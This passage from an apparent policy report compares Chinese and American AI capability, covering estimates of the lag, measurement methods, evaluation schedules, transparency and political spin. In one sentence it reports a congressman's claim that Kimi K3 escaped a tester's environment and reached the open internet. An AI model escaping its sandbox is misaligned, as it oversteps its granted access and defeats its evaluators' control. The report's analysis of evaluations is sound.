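| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months | Matching |
| July 2026 | Lambert | Kimi K3 | 3–5 months, down from 6–9 | Judgement |
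| July 2026 | scaling01 | Best model of each country | 4–5 months | Analyst's comparison |
| July 2026 | Shen, citing analysts | Kimi K3 | Weeks | Judgement |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | Chinese and American AI | Caught up | Judgement |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, hacking | Well behind, no figure in months | Hacking tests |
| Undated | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open models | 4 months | Mozilla's report |
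| November 2026 | House Homeland Security Committee and China committee | Chinese models, hacking | No longer safely 6 months | Review of evidence |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Matching |
| 8 December 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking | Level with a June model (4–5 months) | Matching |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes simply from timing. On 15 July, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which trailed Claude Fable 5 by 8.9 points, or 7.1 months by the one-point rule. Moonshot released K3 the next day, and the gap fell to 5.2 points, or 4.4 months. Evaluators tend to publish just after a strong Chinese release, when the lag is shortest, so the gap they report is usually smaller than the average gap over time.

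The choice of Chinese model also matters. CAISI's eight months refers to V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested. Epoch's scores, which draw on many benchmarks that CAISI does not run, support CAISI's match between V4 Pro (149.2) and GPT-5 (150). But Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro, a score of 151. K2.6 was 7.6 months behind the American trend line, and V4 Pro was 9.3 months behind. CAISI's figure was therefore about right for V4 Pro and probably too high for China's best model.

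The lowest estimates depend heavily on what people counted as catching up, because K3 had caught up on some tasks but not in overall ability. K3 won Arena's front-end coding test and, Axios reported, finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks old, so an estimate in weeks is reasonable for the answers that Arena's users prefer. That estimate does not fit the hacking tests of the same month, in which K3 fell far short, or Epoch's index, where Fable 5 led by five points.

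Several of the higher estimates have a weakness too, because they are averages over long periods and don't measure the current lag. Epoch's seven months is an average since 2023 that includes the spring of 2024, when no Chinese model had yet matched the year-old GPT-4 and the lag reached 14 months.

### Whether the gap is closing

An evaluator needs to apply one method to one set of scores to see a trend. The table does this with Epoch's September 2026 scores and selected models that set Chinese records. The matching column counts from the release of the first American record-holder that was more than one point better.

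| Chinese record-holder | Released | Score | Lag by matching, months | Lag behind trend line, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
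| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

By both methods, the gap widened for about a year after R1 and then narrowed in the middle of 2026. A small change in score can greatly change the lag measured for a single model. If Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 0.06 points less, it would no longer have counted as level with o3, and its lag by matching would have risen from 4.9 months to 6.7. Averaging over every day gives steadier results and avoids the bias towards launch days. The average gap was 3.1 months in the first half of 2025, 5.0 in the second half, 6.2 in the first half of 2026 and 5.5 in July and August.

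R1's small lag may also reflect the tests of early 2025 as much as the model itself. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set cannot measure the gap throughout. They add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. "Nobody" is an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, Chinese models have become much more competitive at paid work even though the lag on Epoch's index is longer than it was for R1. However, changing the tests for each era makes a long-term trend harder to calculate, because part of any change in the gap may come from the new tests.

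The gap can shrink in months while it grows in points. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the leading American model but 14 months behind, because the American frontier had barely moved since GPT-4. In late April 2026, Kimi K2.6 was almost 11 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro but only five months behind by the same rule. Epoch estimates that non-reasoning models advanced by six points a year before the frontier sped up to 14 points a year. When the frontier advances faster, the same difference in points corresponds to a shorter lag.

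A very flat frontier also makes the lag unstable, so it can shrink by many months with little progress. A month after DeepSeek-V2, Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scored less than a point higher. That was enough to match GPT-4, and the lag fell from 14 months to about three.

Most other evaluators' estimates also show that the lag has shortened since 2025 or early 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 by July, and in December AISI judged that the gap "has broadly held" since then. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, though CAISI changed its tests in between. Lambert's fell by three or four months after K3. Epoch's average for open-weight models rose from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026, but the second average covers only the period before K3.

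The evidence therefore supports a real narrowing of the gap between spring and summer 2026, followed by a lag that has stayed at roughly three to five months on the day a new leading Chinese model is released. It does not support extending a trend line from 2023 through 2026 to predict the month when China will overtake the United States. The same caution applies to the widening after R1. Someone extending that trend in April 2026 could have predicted that China would fall a year behind. Epoch also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate of the open-weight lag may be too low.

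### The time until today's best model is matched

All of these lags look backwards. They give the age of the American models that today's best Chinese model equals. A defender who has just read about a dangerous new American model needs to know how long it will take Chinese developers to match that one. If *A*(*t*) is the American frontier at time *t* and *C*(*t*) is the Chinese one, the backward-looking lag *b* and the forward-looking lag *f* satisfy:

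*A*(*t* − *b*) = *C*(*t*)

*C*(*t* + *f*) = *A*(*t*)

The two lags are equal when both frontiers rise steadily at the same speed. Otherwise, today's backward-looking lag can be a poor forecast of the forward-looking lag, *f*, because it depends on past American progress, while *f* depends on future Chinese progress. Nobody can observe *f* until a match occurs, but past cases give some idea of its size. The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores and counts a Chinese model as a match if it came within one point.

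| American record-holder | Released | First Chinese match | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 | 14.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 3.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 5.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
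| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 5.9 |

Since o1, the completed waits have ranged from 5.3 to 7.8 months, longer than most of the lags that evaluators announced when the Chinese models came out. On its launch day, K3 was 4.4 months behind as measured by matching, but GPT-5.2 Pro had gone unmatched for 7.1 months until then. The forward-looking lag measures the gap just before a Chinese release, when it is at a peak, while launch-day estimates measure it at a low point.

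The last row needs care because an evaluator who averaged only the completed waits would leave out the models that are proving hardest to match, and the average would be too low. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use standard methods, called survival analysis, to count those cases as "at least this long". The same methods work here, although nine models are too few for a precise answer.

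An evaluator can also forecast when a Chinese model will match an existing American one by dividing the current gap in points by the speed of Chinese progress. When K3 came out, it was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5. The Chinese frontier had risen by about 13 points a year since the previous July, but by almost 20 a year since January. At the slower speed, a Chinese model would match Fable 5 in early December, and at the faster one, in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October and scored two points above the newer Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index. That fits the faster forecast, though the index uses a different scale from the forecast.

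The current American leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were both out by mid-November 2026. If Chinese models take as long to catch up as they have since o1, one will match them between late April and early July 2027. Matching their hacking ability could take more or less time than matching their general scores, so defenders should forecast it separately. The relevant date for defenders is the release of the weights. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 12 days after the model itself, while those of a closed model such as Qwen4-Max may come out much later or never.

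## Keeping the comparison up to date and credible

An estimate of the gap can be out of date by the time it is published. NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, one day after Moonshot released the stronger Kimi K3. Keeping the estimate current requires repeating the comparison regularly, with rules for when to retest and how to change the tests.

### When to test again

The table shows how long the two government institutes took to publish results on six Chinese models, counting from each model's first release.

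| Model | Evaluator | Days to publication | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 | Ability in four domains, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 7 | Ability in five domains, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 | Ability in four domains, hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 7 | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 34 | Hacking |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI | 46 | Hacking |

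The V4 Pro report shows that a week can be enough for a broad test of ability if the developer publishes the weights at launch. For Kimi K3, the evaluators had a week but did not have the weights, and they tested only hacking. Publication can also add to the delay. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and nine of the 31 days passed between then and the report's release.

Faster evaluations can be less complete. The week-old V4 Pro report had no results on safeguards or hijacking, both of which CAISI included for GLM-5.2. A quick test can also miss behaviour that appears only with wider use. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August that Kimi K3 had since escaped from another tester's environment and reached the open internet. Such an escape is a security problem, and it can also make a score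 unreliable, because a model with internet access may be able to look up the answers.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the press may draw conclusions first. Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead" the day after K3's launch, six days before any government result. A sensible schedule is to publish results from a short core set of tests, chosen beforehand, within a week. The full comparison can follow within about a month of getting the weights, with a note of which early findings changed.

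Evaluators also need a rule for which releases to test, because Chinese developers release far more models than anyone can test in full. A screening test of 100 tasks is cheap to run, but at scores around 50 per cent it can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more between two models scored separately. It can help evaluators decide which model to test next, but the results are too rough to publish as a ranking. Evaluators should also run new tests when a developer releases a model's weights or makes a large update to an existing model, or when someone discovers that a benchmark is faulty.

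All six reports in the table followed a Chinese release, which is when the lag is usually shortest. A strong American release changes the gap just as much, so evaluators should also publish estimates on fixed dates, such as every quarter. On 6 December, the newest Chinese model evaluated in NIST's list of CAISI publications was GLM-5.3, and that evaluation covered only hacking. The latest estimate of the overall gap on the list therefore dated from July, before Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

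### Replacing tests without breaking the series

Tests become too easy, so an evaluator has to replace them. If it replaces them all at once, it cannot tell whether a change in the gap came from the models or the tests. It can avoid this by keeping some old tests or by running some models on both the old and new sets.

Suppose four models take both the old and new tests. They score 740, 800, 1,000 and 1,250 on the old scale, and 792, 846, 1,055 and 1,297 on the new one. The new scores are higher by 52, 46, 55 and 47 points, an average of 50. A new model that scores 1,010 on the new scale would therefore score about 960 on the old one. If one of the four had scored 150 points higher on the new scale, the new tests would probably favour that model's strengths, and the evaluator should investigate before including that model in the average.

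Four linking models may be enough. CAISI gave V4 Pro's overall score a margin of error of 28 points. If every score had an independent error of that size, the margin of error on the four models' average shift in score would be 28 × √2/√4, or about 20 points. In CAISI's May results, the American frontier gained roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so an error of 20 points would change the lag by about 11 days.

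CAISI keeps old results in the calculation and refits the whole scale each time. For GLM-5.2, it combined nine current tests with six "historical" ones: Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking, Breakpoint for software, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU for science and knowledge. This keeps older models that were run only on the earlier tests on the same scale as newer ones.

Some of these tests make much better links than others. When CAISI tested seven models in late 2025, their scores ranged from 16.7 to 73.5 per cent on Cybench, but only from 85.5 to 90.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Under CAISI's statistical model, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of solving it. A task that a model solves 97 per cent of the time gives about a ninth as much information as one it solves half the time. Evaluators should therefore introduce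 a new test while the old one still separates the leading models, and run both for several releases.

The nine current and six historical tests add up to 15, the number in the July scale. This suggests that CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, which could explain some of the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six.

Refitting also revises old scores, because new results change the estimates of how hard each task is. An evaluator should keep every earlier version of the scale available and show the original and revised figures side by side. Otherwise someone who quoted last spring's gap correctly may appear to have made a mistake.

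### What a report has to publish

Readers can check a comparison only if they know which model versions the evaluator tested, how and when. They also need the uncertainty, the weights, the results for each task and evidence that the evaluator chose the tests before seeing the scores. A report should also come with a record of corrections. The table applies this list to three of CAISI's reports, the last written with UK AISI.

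| Item | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May | GLM-5.2, July | Kimi K3, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Scaffold, budgets, reasoning levels | Scaffold, budgets, prompt, numerical precision | Token limit and number of attempts for the network attack |
| Access to the Chinese model | CAISI's cloud servers | CAISI's cloud servers | Hosting affected the choice of tests, no details |
| Uncertainty | Margins for overall scores | Standard errors for each test, overall margins in charts | Margins in charts |
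| Tests fixed in advance | Yes | No statement | No statement |
| Weights | Equal for domains and for tests within them | No statement | No statement |
| Results for each task | None | None | Totals for each stage of an exploit |
| Explanation of later changes | None for the update of 2 May | None for a figure from 17 July in a document dated 8 July | None for the update of 12 August |

CAISI does well on settings and reasonably well on uncertainty, but it is weakest on corrections. The two updates may have fixed only spelling mistakes, and the late figure in the GLM-5.2 report is only Z.ai's market value, but a reader who finds that a number differs from an earlier copy has no way to learn why. Adding a dated line to describe each change would solve this problem and would take almost no effort.

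In its May report, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method "in the near future". Seven months later, NIST's list of the centre's publications did not include one. The July report on GLM-5.2 added a definition of a frontier model and explained that the trend lines start with OpenAI's o1, but it left out the weights that the May report had given.

The missing account would need to explain more than the weights. CAISI describes its statistical model as one for answers that are either correct or incorrect, but PortBench and ExploitBench both give partial credit. CAISI has to convert these results before it can fit the model to them, and the method it chooses could change the gap on the two tests where American models lead by most. An outside statistician would also need a table showing which of the 35 models took which tests.

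CAISI invites criticism of its general guidance. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. It could also invite comments on its method for comparing countries.

### Political use of the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence of national success. Soon after its publication, he posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continued to lead because it was home to the world's greatest innovators.

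UK AISI and CAISI had labeled their evaluation "preliminary" in its title. They had tested only hacking, so their results could not establish who led in AI generally, and they did not explain the American lead. Lutnick was probably right that K3 was behind overall, since Epoch AI's index also put it behind Claude Fable 5. But he didn't mention that K3 had outperformed every earlier open-weight model the institutes tested, or that it had completed a whole network attack once, and those findings were more urgent for defenders.

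He had responded to CAISI's first DeepSeek report in much the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025), he wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The article pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2.

Commentators, like politicians, sometimes go beyond the published findings. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said the joint assessment had concluded that K3 was probably closer to six months behind in hacking. The assessment's text gives no lag in months, though readers could try to estimate one from a chart it includes. Evaluators can make this less likely by opening their reports with a one-sentence conclusion that includes what they did not test.

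None of this is evidence that anyone altered a score. Control over what CAISI publishes is a more serious concern. Khanna cited press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments and that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained about its leadership. Collin Burns lost the top job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. NIST's director then took over temporarily.

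Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and in his letter he asks for explanations without proving the allegations. But one of his complaints is easy to check. CAISI measured political censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 and published no such results in its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was to study the subject but publish "as appropriate", which allows it to stop publishing results.

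Selective publication can bias a series even when every published number is correct. If officials released only the reports in which American models had a large lead, the average published gap would overstate the real one. An evaluator can guard against this by announcing each test when it begins and committing to a publication date, so that the public could tell if a report failed to appear. It could still withhold details that would help attackers.

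The centre's mandate adds to the doubts. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, lists among its duties assessing American and foreign systems and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence". Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that the Homeland Security Secretary corrected a reporter's wording while a communications failure was grounding flights nationwide. Foreign readers may reasonably want confirmation of the centre's results from elsewhere, although a new name does not make its tests less accurate.

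### Choosing between evaluators

| Evaluator | Access | Incentives | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Often the best, including American models with outer safeguards off | Ministers may want a particular result | Detailed methods, some secret tests |
| University | Usually public versions and open weights | Academic credit, and sometimes ties to a developer | Often good, since other researchers need the data |
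| Testing company | Varies with its contracts | Sales to developers and buyers | Public scores, often private tasks |
| AI developer | Full access to its own models and rivals' open weights | Making its own models look better or safer | Chooses what to release |
| Joint international team | Whatever the partners can pool | Partners check each other but may share interests | Limited to what all partners agree to release |

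No type of evaluator is best on all three counts, so agreement between several of them is worth more than a very precise result from one. GLM-5.3 is a good example, because at least five organisations published findings on its hacking ability within a few months.

CAISI and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic were among those who evaluated GLM-5.3. Irregular, a security research firm, tested the model on 13 complex attack scenarios. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing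 attack code. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind the leading closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

These findings come from organisations with different interests, and together they make it very likely that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open models. They agree less on how far behind it was, since Anthropic's comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, implies a shorter lag than Epoch's index does. Both may be right, because Anthropic was describing one skill and Epoch was combining many results. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to emphasise the dangers of a rival's model, whereas Epoch does not sell models.

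CAISI's joint report with UK AISI is somewhat more credible than one by CAISI alone, because a foreign partner makes it harder for one government to bias the results. But Britain is a close American ally, so Chinese readers would have more reason to trust a test that a Chinese institute had helped run.

CAISI and a Chinese institute such as CAICT could run a first joint test without revealing private tests or giving each other access to closed models. Each would download the same two open-weight models, one from each country, and run the same public benchmarks with settings agreed in advance. If their scores matched, each would have some reason to trust the other's testing. If the scores differed, they could compare logs task by task to find the cause. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science has published a list of evaluation practices that could help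 them agree on the settings.

Closed models and private tests would be much harder to include, because one side would have to show its tasks to the other side's model. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without revealing it. This software might eventually let one country's institute test the other's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Because the president rejected broader cooperation with China on AI safety in October, even the simpler exercise may have to start as a collaboration between universities.

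### Downloads, usage and computing power

Test scores do not show whether people use a model. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI found that its first-month downloads were only a tenth of DeepSeek-R1's and less than a twentieth of those for OpenAI's gpt-oss. First-month downloads are a fairer comparison than total downloads because older models have had longer to accumulate them.

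Downloads are still a rough measure of adoption. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same files every day. Smaller models also attract people who want to experiment on their own computers, which probably raised the count for gpt-oss. Closed models can't be downloaded, so downloads are useful only for comparing open ones.

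Token counts come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, handled about 85 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the 30 days to 7 October 2026, more than for any other model, according to China Daily. GLM 5.3 Flash came third with 55.2 trillion, followed by a Tencent model, and two Xiaomi models were also in the top ten.

At least five of the ten most-used models on the platform were therefore Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers willing to switch models, and its figures leave out people who use ChatGPT, Claude or a Chinese app directly. Token counts also favour cheap models and agents that reread long texts. If Chinese models handled 70 per cent of a platform's tokens at $0.30 per million and American models handled the rest at $5, the Chinese models would earn only about 12 per cent of the revenue.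 An evaluator interested in commercial strength should report spending alongside tokens.

Computing power is a better guide to what may come next, because developers need it both to train stronger models and to serve more users. Counting chips is not enough. A rough estimate of usable computing power is:

usable power = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice

If one country has 100,000 chips that run at half the speed of another country's, and achieves 25 per cent of that speed in practice, it has the equivalent of 12,500 of the faster chips running at full speed. If the other country has 50,000 of the faster chips and achieves 40 per cent of their full speed, it has the equivalent of 20,000, despite owning half as many chips. The percentage of full speed achieved may be especially important in China. CAICT's former president, Yu Xiaohui, told China Daily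 that Chinese chips often use different software systems, so developers spend more time adapting models to them.

Counting chips by location can also mislead. In CFR's discussion, McGuire said the White House had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If the accusation is true, a count of chips inside China would exclude them, and official sales figures would exclude any that were smuggled. Analysts should therefore estimate how much computing power each country's developers control, wherever it is, and give a wide range.
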